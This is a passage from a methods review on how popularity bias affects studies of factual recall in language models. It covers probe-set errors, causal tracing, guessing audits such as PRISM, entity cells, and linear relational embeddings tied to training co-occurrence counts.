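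RiDiC sets its popularity borders using all entities with an English article, but samples only from those with reasonably complete articles. The researchers note that this slightly favours popular entities. Excluding articles that editors had marked as incomplete removed more than half of the rivers, so the river "tail" consists of the better-documented obscure ones.

RiDiC's overall scores also need reweighting before they apply beyond the dataset. GPT-5's score for rivers, the share of its statements that the evidence supported, was 0.74 in the head, 0.63 in the torso and 0.50 in the tail. The reported overall score of 0.55 reflects the dataset's own mix of these bands. Weighting by page views, with a third for each band, gives 0.62. Weighting by number of rivers would give a figure much closer to 0.50. The balancing by region also affects the weights, because a river's chance of selection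 depends on its continent as well as its band.

### Checking facts about obscure entities

Errors in the probe set can look like an effect of popularity. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both the head and the tail, but the knowledge base has the wrong answer for 2% of head triples and 10% of tail triples. The model will score about 88% in the head and 81% in the tail. If it answered only 15% of tail questions correctly, the same errors would lower its tail score by just 1.5 points, so wrong answers in the tail distort scores more as models improve.

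It is unclear how much worse the data on obscure entities are. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 prominent topics with 1,000 random entities. It checked whether the subject and object of each triple were of the right type, which catches errors such as "Baghdad" given as a person's occupation. About 86% of triples in each group showed no contradiction, averaged over subject areas. This is mildly reassuring, but a triple with the right types can still be false. For example, Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles and Wikipedia gave it as 156.

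Comparing each triple with Wikipedia catches some of these errors, but Wikipedia isn't always consistent. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in the encyclopedia, based on 23 confirmed cases among 700 sampled facts. When a triple and Wikipedia disagree, the researcher needs a third source. Even if an audit of 100 tail triples finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

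Difficulty filters can make the problem worse. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes some bad questions, but a question whose answer in the knowledge base is wrong still passes the filter if every model disagrees with that answer, and it will tend to end up in the hardest tier.

Outdated facts are easier to avoid. Sun and colleagues excluded attributes that change over time and, outside DBpedia, entities too recent for their popularity to be measured. Maharjan and Liu took their facts from a copy of Wikipedia dated January 1, 2023, so that the facts would predate the training of their main models. Birthplaces don't change, so an old copy mainly keeps out those that someone discovered or added later. For relations that change, such as "headquarters" or "chief executive", the copy should date from near the end of the period covered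 by the model's training text.

A correct answer can also count as wrong because the knowledge base doesn't list it. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) describes a question about mathematicians who have principles named after them. The dataset listed only some of the correct answers. This problem probably affects obscure entities more, because their entries contain fewer facts. Andrade and colleagues found an average of about 4 triples per random entity and 107 per prominent one.

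In RiDiC, the scores of two small models rose by 1 to 5 points for tail entities and fell by 1 to 7 points for head entities when the checking program could use Wikipedia search results as well as the entity's own article. The rise suggests that the article alone had been too short to confirm some true statements. The fall probably happened because irrelevant passages caused checking errors, so not all of the narrowing between head and tail scores is a correction. A simple test for any probe set is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong in each popularity band and count how many are right.

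Adding a detail to the question helps when an obscure entity shares its name with a famous one. Li added a year, country, region or genre to questions about Wikidata entities and left researchers with very common names out of the sample. This doesn't always work. When Sun and colleagues asked who wrote *Choke*, "published in 1996", GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods, because Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with that title. The detail also shouldn't give away the answer, so a birth year is safer than a nationality in a question about a birthplace. It should appear in every question, because otherwise the wording will differ between popular and obscure subjects.

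Language models can help find ambiguous names, but they may be too lenient. Giordano and Razniewski had a model rate entities for ambiguity and suitability, and its ratings were nearly a point higher than a human's on a five-point scale.

Finally, the training text may never state the fact, in which case a wrong answer is not evidence of how well the model learns from rare mentions. If the training data is open, the researcher can look up the passages that mention the subject, and a tail entity may have few enough to read them all. For such entities, searching by LMEnt's entity labels usually finds only a few more correct passages than searching by name, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that a few matter when the total is so small.

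When the training data is closed, the researcher can at least require a source sentence for each fact, as *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* does. A source sentence shows that the fact was available, though not that a particular model trained on it. It is better to mark triples without a source than to delete them, because deleting them changes the population and may remove more triples from the tail than from the head.

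### Relations without a tail

Some relations have no obscure subjects. There are only about 200 countries, so a researcher can't draw 200 from each of three popularity bands for "capital of a country" or "official language of a country". Even the least-known country almost certainly gets far more page views than the typical person in PopQA's birthplace questions, who had about 210 a month. The same is true of chemical elements, planets and US presidents.

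Splitting such a relation into its own head, torso and tail hides the problem. A country in the "tail" of countries may still be more popular than most people in the "head" of a set of minor athletes. Reweighting doesn't help either, because it can only increase the weight of items already in the sample, and no country has only 210 views a month.

Widening the class of subjects can add obscure entities to a relation. PopQA's "capital" questions, for example, include shires and districts as well as countries. But this changes the kind of fact the relation covers, and the names of small districts contain the name of their capital more often than country names do.

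Even when a sample includes obscure subjects, the answers can all be well known. If a question asks which country a village is in, the answer is one of about 200 familiar names, so the model has a fair chance of guessing it however obscure the village is.

If the subjects of two relations overlap in popularity, a researcher can compare the relations within that overlap, using the matching methods described in "Separating popularity from the effect under study". If the subjects don't overlap, as with countries and minor athletes, no sample can show whether a difference comes from the relations or from their subjects' popularity.

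## Checking a claim about where facts are stored

Most research on where a model stores facts applies the known-answer filter, which favours well-known entities. Some of the correct answers it keeps are guesses, and the share of guesses is probably larger for obscure entities.

### Causal tracing

Most claims about location build on causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method works like this:

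1. Run the model normally, save every hidden state, and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting representations of the subject's tokens. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved state at one token position in one layer. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and see how much of the lost probability returns.
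4. Do this for every position and layer, and average the results over many facts.

Let $P$ be the probability of the answer in the normal run, $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability in the noisy run with state $h$ restored. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them.

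Meng and colleagues then restored only the output of the MLP blocks or only the output of attention. Restoring a single block made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. This evidence therefore supports a claim about a stretch of about ten layers, not about a single layer.

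In a further test, they froze the MLP outputs at their noisy values before restoring a state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention did not have this effect.

They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They supported this by changing the weights of a single middle MLP layer so that the model produced a new answer for a chosen fact.

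Successfully editing a fact at one location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there, though. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can also change a fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing identifies, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Tracing may still be right about where the model normally recalls the fact, since editing only tests where the fact can be changed.

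The location also varies between models. Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first layers plays a larger role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributes more than the MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Researchers who make a claim about location therefore need to specify both the model and the kind of entity.

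### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

To study how information moves from the subject to the answer, Geva and colleagues blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier positions, across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

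They also used the *logit lens*, a technique that applies the model's final output step to hidden states to translate them into words. At the last token of "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 words in the upper layers were related to the subject. Cancelling the output of the early MLP blocks cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

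Geva and colleagues therefore describe three steps. Early MLP blocks add facts about the subject at its last position, information from the relation's words moves to the final position, and attention then extracts the requested fact. For 68% of prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the final position.

This account gives early MLP blocks and attention a larger role than Meng and colleagues' account does. Geva and colleagues found that in about 30% of the cases where attention picked out the answer in GPT-2 XL, the attention weights themselves linked the subject to the answer. So some knowledge may be stored in attention, even in the model that Meng and colleagues studied.

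Both accounts are based on CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 of them. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the same number for Meng and colleagues, who themselves report averages over a random sample of 1,000.

### What the known-answer filter does to the sample

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), for example, used the filter to select 10,000 test items based on CounterFact. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) used a looser version that accepts a fact if the right answer is among the model's top ten predictions.

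Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 facts from each popularity band, and the model's accuracy is 80% in the head, 45% in the torso and 15% in the tail, as in the earlier example. The filter leaves 1,400 facts, of which 57% come from the head and 11% from the tail.

Now suppose that 10 of the tail's 15 percentage points are lucky guesses. The model then recalls 50 of the 1,000 tail facts and guesses 100 of the other 950, a success rate of 10.5%. If it guesses equally well in the other bands when it can't recall the answer, the filtered set looks like this:

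| Band | Facts that pass | Share of filtered set | Recalled | Guessed | Guesses as share of band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 800 | 57% | 776 | 24 | 3% |
| Torso | 450 | 32% | 385 | 65 | 14% |
| Tail | 150 | 11% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

An average over the whole set mainly shows how the model recalls facts about well-known entities. Plotting the tail separately doesn't solve the problem, because the model guesses two thirds of the tail facts. If tracing gave different locations for the head and the tail, the model might store obscure facts somewhere else, or the tail might contain more guesses.

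Drawing more tail facts helps only with sample size. The researcher would need to draw about 1,333 tail facts to have 200 left after the filter, and about 133 of those 200 would still be guesses.

Averaging can tilt the result further towards popular entities. The indirect effect is a difference in probability, so a fact whose answer falls from 90% to 10% under noise can contribute up to 80 points, while one that falls from 6% to 1% can contribute only 5. If models are more confident about popular entities, those entities count for more even in a balanced sample. Saynova and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each indirect effect by the size of the total effect:

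$$\text{NIE}(h) = \frac{P_{*,h} - P_*}{|P - P_*|}$$

This gives the share of the lost probability that the restored state brings back. The share is limited to between −1 and 1 because dividing by a very small total effect can produce extreme values.

### How models get facts right by guessing

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that the original BERT often guesses from names. For example, when tested on the native languages of five French-speaking actors, the smaller BERT predicted French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Its correct answer for Marais is therefore poor evidence that it had learned anything about him.

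To measure the effect, they removed two kinds of question from LAMA:

- They removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the manufacturer of the Fiat Multipla. These made up 12% of all triples and 81% of those for "manufacturer".
- For relations such as native language and birthplace, they asked BERT where each part of a person's name is common. If the right answer was among BERT's top three, they removed the question. This took out 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

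The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2% when the questions were removed. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector that represents the entity, removing the same questions lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the removed questions were easy for BERT because of the names themselves, not because the entities were better known.

A model can also guess from the wording of the prompt. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second version of LAMA in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. The five most common answers covered 48% of the questions in LAMA but only 8% in the new set. The larger BERT still kept giving the same few answers, and its five most common predictions covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in the new set.

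BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5% on a set with evenly spread answers. Guessing may not account for the whole fall, because such a set also contains more obscure objects, which models recall less well. Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence of guessing when they hid the subject. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included.

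They also found that a prompt can score well without expressing the relation. For "work location", the prompt "x was born in y" got 40% of the answers right, while "x used to work in y" got 11%. The birthplace prompt leads the model to name large cities, which are also the most common answers for work location.

Chughtai and colleagues found parts of a model that could produce such guesses. Attention has many parallel units called *heads*, each gathering its own mixture of information. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads in Pythia-2.8B attend to the subject and raise the probability of words linked to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to the relation and raise the probability of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and MLP blocks also raise the probability of answers of the right kind.

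The model adds up all these contributions. Even when it recalls a fact, part of the answer's score comes from components that would raise that score for any subject, so the difference between recall and guessing is partly one of degree. If the subject contributes less when it is obscure, the model's answers about obscure subjects would depend more on the relation. Testing this would require separate results for popular and obscure subjects.

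### The audit of the 1,209 items

Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 CounterFact items for both kinds of guessing. To find guesses from the prompt, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and looked at whether the model's original answer was still among its top ten. When the subject was a person, they also asked the model in which city, country or language the name is common. They then looked up each subject's Wikipedia page views for 2019. They treated subjects with fewer than 1,000 views, apparently a monthly average, as unlikely to be in the model's memory.

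| Page views | Possible guess | No sign of guessing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No figure | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

Only the 478 items about better-known subjects with no sign of guessing, or 40% of the set, looked to them like probable recall.

However, the other 60% aren't all guesses. Most people with Italian names in such data are Italian, so a model that has stored a person's nationality will often give the answer that the name suggests. The checks show only that a guess from the name would have worked, so they can't identify which answers were guesses.

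The table gives some reason to doubt that the checks reliably identify guesses. Reliable checks should flag a much larger share of the obscure subjects, because the model has less to recall about them. They flagged 47% of the obscure subjects and 41% of the better-known ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either the checks miss many guesses about obscure subjects, as Saynova and colleagues suspect, or they flag many facts that the model does recall.

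The cutoff of 1,000 page views is also only a rule of thumb. It may be reasonable for GPT-2 XL, but the largest current models store many facts about subjects with few page views. A researcher who repeats the audit on a newer model should set the cutoff from that model's results.

The set contains relatively few obscure subjects. About 31% of the subjects with page-view figures had fewer than 1,000 views, compared with 85% of the 100 PopQA birthplace subjects described earlier. The two samples cover different relations, so the filter probably explains only part of the difference.

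Some problems came from how Meng and colleagues prepared the prompts. They had GPT-2 XL continue a CounterFact template until it produced the right object, then used all the text before that object as the prompt. The generated text could therefore contain a hint. One prompt ends with "plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" an easy answer for any subject. Eight prompts contain the word "not". In one of them, Louis Bonaparte's language "is not the language of the", but "French" still counts as correct.

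The total effect helps find such items. For 22 items, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, and for another 37 it lowered the probability by less than 40%. If an answer stays likely when noise obscures the subject, it can't depend much on a stored fact about that subject. Causal tracing already produces the total effect for each item, so researchers can run this check with almost no extra work.

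### PRISM and its four scenarios

Saynova and colleagues then built PRISM, a method for making test sets that separate recall from other ways of completing a prompt. They made one set each for GPT-2 XL and for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, using seven relations such as place of birth, citizenship and "capital of". Each set has four scenarios:

| Scenario | Subjects | Requirements | Example from GPT-2 XL |
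| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact fact recall | Real, above 1,000 page views | Same answer under at least five wordings, correct, no sign of guessing | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented names | Same answer under at least five wordings, one detected kind of guessing | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine |
| Guesswork | Real, below 1,000 page views | Answer appears under only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia |
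| Generic language | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | Next word isn't a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |

An answer counts as appearing under a wording if it is among the model's top three answers. It has to be correct only for recall items, such as one about Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin. Serok Nuvrome doesn't exist, so no answer about where it comes from can be correct.

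They ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario and repeated Geva and colleagues' experiment of blocking attention. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Scenario | Where restored states matter most | Drop from blocking the subject | Drop from blocking other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact fact recall | Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristics | No single position | Almost none | 20% |
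| Guesswork | Late layers at the end of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language | Late layers at the end of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

The peak that led Meng and colleagues to their conclusion appears only in exact recall. PRISM supports their conclusion in that respect, since the middle MLP layers stand out when the model most plausibly uses a stored fact and not when it continues an ordinary sentence. Causal tracing on both Llama 2 models gave broadly similar results.

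The result for heuristics is odd, because a guess from a name has to use the name. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two kinds of guess, blocking the subject made guesses from the prompt more likely and guesses from names only slightly less likely. One possible reason is that information about the name had reached other positions before the blocked layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss information that moves this way.

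Saynova and colleagues also ran causal tracing on a mixture of prompts, about one third each from recall, heuristics and guesswork. The average again showed a peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, although two thirds of the prompts came from scenarios without that peak. The recall items dominated the average even more when the results were not divided by the total effect. An average can therefore show a clear peak even if most of the individual facts behave differently.

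PRISM's scenarios also differ in the popularity of their subjects, so its results alone don't show that models recall famous facts in the middle layers and guess obscure ones in the late layers. The recall subjects all have more than 1,000 page views, the guesswork subjects all have fewer, and the invented subjects have none. If the middle-layer peak appeared whenever a model processed a familiar name, whether or not it recalled the fact, PRISM could produce much the same results.

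A test set that separates these explanations would need recalled facts about obscure subjects and guesses about well-known ones. Facts that contradict what the subject's name suggests are a good source for the first group. If a model gives French as Daniel Ceccaldi's native language under every wording of the prompt, it can't be relying on his Italian-sounding surname. The researcher would still have to check that the wording alone doesn't suggest French.

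The results have some other weaknesses:

- GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts cover only 191 different facts, so the 1,000 prompts used for tracing include many rewordings of the same fact. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.
- The main results use the prompts on which the model was most confident. With low-confidence prompts, the end of the prompt mattered more. Confidence may also vary with popularity, which makes it another difference between the scenarios.
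- An invented name can still call up a real person. GPT-2 XL linked the made-up Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The checks for guessing missed this case, so it didn't enter the final set, but other names may have similar associations.

Saynova and colleagues also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing results. It was right for 73% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, compared with 25% by chance. The network may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. With so few recalled facts, rewordings of the same fact could also raise the score if they appeared in both the training and test data.

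### Entity cells as a test case

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, make a more specific claim about location. They looked for single neurons that give a model access to what it has stored about one entity, and called them entity cells. A neuron here is one channel of an MLP block. It responds to a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector scaled by the strength of its response.

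They started with 200 popular entities from PopQA. For each one, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded how strongly every neuron responded at the last token of the name. They scored each neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's response relative to its usual level on general prompts. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and by a similar amount in every prompt about the entity.

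In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers for 99% of the entities. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, whose names are ordinary words.

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues reversed and amplified their output. Doing this to the neuron for Barack Obama reduced a normalized measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test.

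They then tested whether activating an entity's neuron could retrieve facts about that entity when the question didn't name it. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average hidden state of many entities, and activated the chosen entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five for 63.3% of the questions. The rate was 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron, and also 1.8% when they used the average state alone.

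These are strong results for the questions tested, but those questions had passed several filters. The entities were popular, and their neurons had to pass the suppression test, which left 262 questions. The 63.3% success rate covers only the 109 of these that the model answered correctly when given the name. The successes are about 26% of all 262. Yona and colleagues also chose the best activation strength for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

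Some neurons also seem to represent something broader than one entity. The published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured responses at the last token. But the neurons can't be responding only to exact spelling, since Paris had the same top neuron when written in several scripts.

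The evidence was much weaker in models from other families:

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally deeper and more spread out. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron affected the comparison entity as well.

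The study therefore supports a claim about many popular entities in one model, but provides very little evidence about obscure ones. Yona and colleagues note that the clearest trends are for popular entities. There is also reason to doubt that every entity has its own neuron. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 MLP neurons per layer, or roughly 114,000 in its first six layers, while English Wikipedia has millions of articles. For most entities it has learned about, the model must use some other representation, such as combinations of neurons.

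Running the same test on obscure entities would be useful, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. If the model had guessed an answer from the relation alone, suppressing a neuron for the subject would not change the answer, even if that neuron gave access to other facts about the subject. The researcher would first need to find facts about obscure entities that the model clearly recalls.

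### Comparisons between popularity bands

Very few studies compare where a model processes or stores facts about popular and obscure entities. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) comes closest. It divided PopQA questions into head, torso and tail groups of 50 and used the logit lens to follow the probability of the right answer through the layers of Llama 2 models. For head questions, the models' predictions approached the right answer in earlier layers.

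This could mean that models retrieve popular facts earlier, but a difference in accuracy could produce the same pattern. Bajpai and colleagues measured the distance between the model's prediction and a distribution that gives the correct token a probability of 1. That distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) equals

$$-\log p(\text{correct token})$$

When the model gets a question wrong, the gap between its prediction and the right answer usually stays large in every layer. The model will therefore appear to approach the right answer more slowly on a group of questions where it makes more mistakes, even if it retrieves the facts it knows in the same layers for every group. A fair comparison would use only facts the model recalls and measure each answer's progress towards its own final probability.

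Bajpai and colleagues also defined a question's popularity as the average page views of its subject and object, so a question about an unknown village in a famous country could fall in the head group. They found that models attend less to the important words in popular questions, but name length may partly explain this. They used the highest attention score among the tokens of interest, and obscure names tend to have more tokens, which gives more chances for a high score. They read out internal states without changing them, so their study can't show which states the model's answer depends on.

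*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) links training frequency to internal components more directly. It tests whether a model names a country's real capital or a false one given in the prompt, such as London for Poland. Models chose the real capital more often when the country appeared more often in the training text, and reducing the weight of a particular attention head made them more likely to choose the false one. But the test concerns how a model settles a conflict between its memory and the prompt, so it doesn't show that facts about rare and common countries are stored in different places. The countries it tests are also not truly obscure.

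There is little evidence either way on whether models store facts about obscure entities in the same place as facts about well-known ones. Gottesman and colleagues' LMEnt models would be practical for testing this, because their training text is already labelled by entity. Gottesman and colleagues class 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia as torso or tail. But these small models recall few rare facts, so a researcher would have to test a great many tail facts to find enough to trace.

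## Checking a claim about how a relation is represented

Researchers study both where a model recalls a fact and whether it gets from subject to object in the same way for every subject in a relation. Much of the evidence on the second question comes from linear relational embeddings (LREs), which work very well for some relations, such as a country's capital, and hardly at all for others, such as a person's father. Countries are also far better known than most people's fathers, so popularity might explain part of the difference.

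### How researchers fit an LRE

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embeddings around 2000 as a way to represent relations in neural networks. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether language models had come to use something similar without anyone designing them to. They approximated the model's route from subject to answer by

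$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state from a chosen layer at the last token of the subject's name. The model computes the next token from the output $o$, which is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The matrix $W$, the offset $b$ and the number $\beta$ stay the same for every subject in the relation.

For the relation "plays the instrument", the method works like this:

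1. Take eight triples, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Write a prompt for each one that starts with the other seven as worked examples and ends with "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Run the model on each prompt $i$ and save the two states, $s_i$ and $o_i$.
3. For each prompt, compute the Jacobian $J_i$. This matrix gives the change in each number of $o$ for a tiny change in each number of $s$.
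4. Average over the eight prompts:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} (o_i - J_i s_i)$$

5. Multiply $W$ by $\beta$.

Hernandez and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for which $W$ has more than 16 million entries. Eight examples can be enough to estimate $W$ because each one provides a full matrix of slopes. An ordinary linear regression would use only one pair of states from each example, and it did worse when fitted to eight examples.

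The factor $\beta$ corrects a slope that is too flat. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as $W$ predicted. They set $\beta$ to 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also apply $\beta$ inside the offset, which lets them rewrite the whole approximation as

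$$o \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left[\, o_i + \beta J_i (s - s_i) \,\right]$$

The first term is an average that is the same for every subject, and only the second term varies. If $\beta$ is too small, the first term dominates, and the LRE gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

### Faithfulness and causality

*Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the model have the same top token, whether or not that token is correct. Hernandez and colleagues applied the known-answer filter, so in their results the model's answer is correct.

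An LRE that ignores the subject can still have a low but nonzero faithfulness score. When Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which leaves only the offset, faithfulness averaged 17% across relations, compared with 59% at $\beta = 2.25$.

To measure *causality*, they ran the LRE backwards. The model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and that Cat Stevens plays the guitar. Let $o$ be the output state for Davis and $o'$ the one for Stevens. The change to Davis's state that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar" is

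$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that uses only its strongest directions. The researchers add $\Delta s$ to Davis's hidden state and let the model finish the computation. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction, and causality is the share of edits that succeed.

Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, so an LRE can be good enough to steer the model even when it often fails to predict the model's answer. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when the researchers chose each relation's layer to maximize causality, and 0.74 when they chose it to maximize faithfulness. A comparison between studies therefore needs to specify which score it uses and how the researchers chose the layer.

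### Why some relations look linear

For almost half of the 47 relations, faithfulness in GPT-J was above 60%. These are some of the results:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport a person plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
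| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The results suggest that some relations are linear and others are not. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that GPT-J must use a more complicated method to identify a company's chief executive, since no linear method they tried exceeded 6% even though the model often names the right person. They suggested that the model can't encode an answer linearly in a single layer when there are too many possible answers, as with the names of people and companies.

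The number of answers a relation has can't fully explain its faithfulness. In the paper's own data, the relation between a Pokémon and its evolved form has only 44 answers and a faithfulness of 15%, while English comparatives, such as "bigger" for "big", have 57 answers and a faithfulness of 98%.

### Co-occurrence counts as an explanation

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the explanation in the training text. They fitted LREs for 25 factual relations from the same dataset in GPT-J and in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models.

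For the OLMo models, the researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. Training splits long documents into several sequences, so counting by sequence excludes pairs of names that the model never processed together. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and repeated the comparison at eight points in training. For GPT-J, they counted by document because they couldn't reconstruct its training sequences. This difference in method matters little, since the two kinds of count agreed closely for OLMo.

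They then averaged the counts over the triples in each relation and compared the average with causality. They preferred causality to faithfulness because a model that keeps predicting the same token, as models do early in training, is easy to imitate. Average co-occurrence correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

Relations consistently had a causality above 0.9 once their average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this. Some relations below these counts also had good LREs.

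These thresholds apply to a relation's average count. If one triple in a set of 20 has a count of 20,000 and the rest have zero, the average is 1,000. The thresholds therefore can't show how often a model must see a particular fact before its state for that subject fits the LRE.

The training checkpoints add some support. Relations with high enough co-occurrence counts already had good LREs after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. This suggests these counts matter more than how long the model has trained. But the relations with the highest counts early on probably also have the highest counts at the end, so another property of those relations could still be responsible. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text.

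The clearest exception is the relation between stars and constellations. The larger OLMo model answered 84% of these questions correctly after five worked examples, but the LRE's causality score was only 44%, and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. So a model can answer questions about a relation well even when an LRE is a poor description of how it does so.

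Some stars in the dataset have names that contain an abbreviation of the answer. For example, "Cnc" in "rho01 Cnc" stands for the constellation Cancer. The model may answer many of these questions by expanding the abbreviation instead of recalling facts about individual stars. That would explain the high accuracy despite the low counts and make the relation a poor example of how models represent obscure facts.

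Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate training frequency from LRE scores, which could be useful for models whose training data isn't public. They trained a regression on one model's scores and applied it to another's. On GPT-J, the regression estimated an object's frequency to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a version that used only answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. Estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average.

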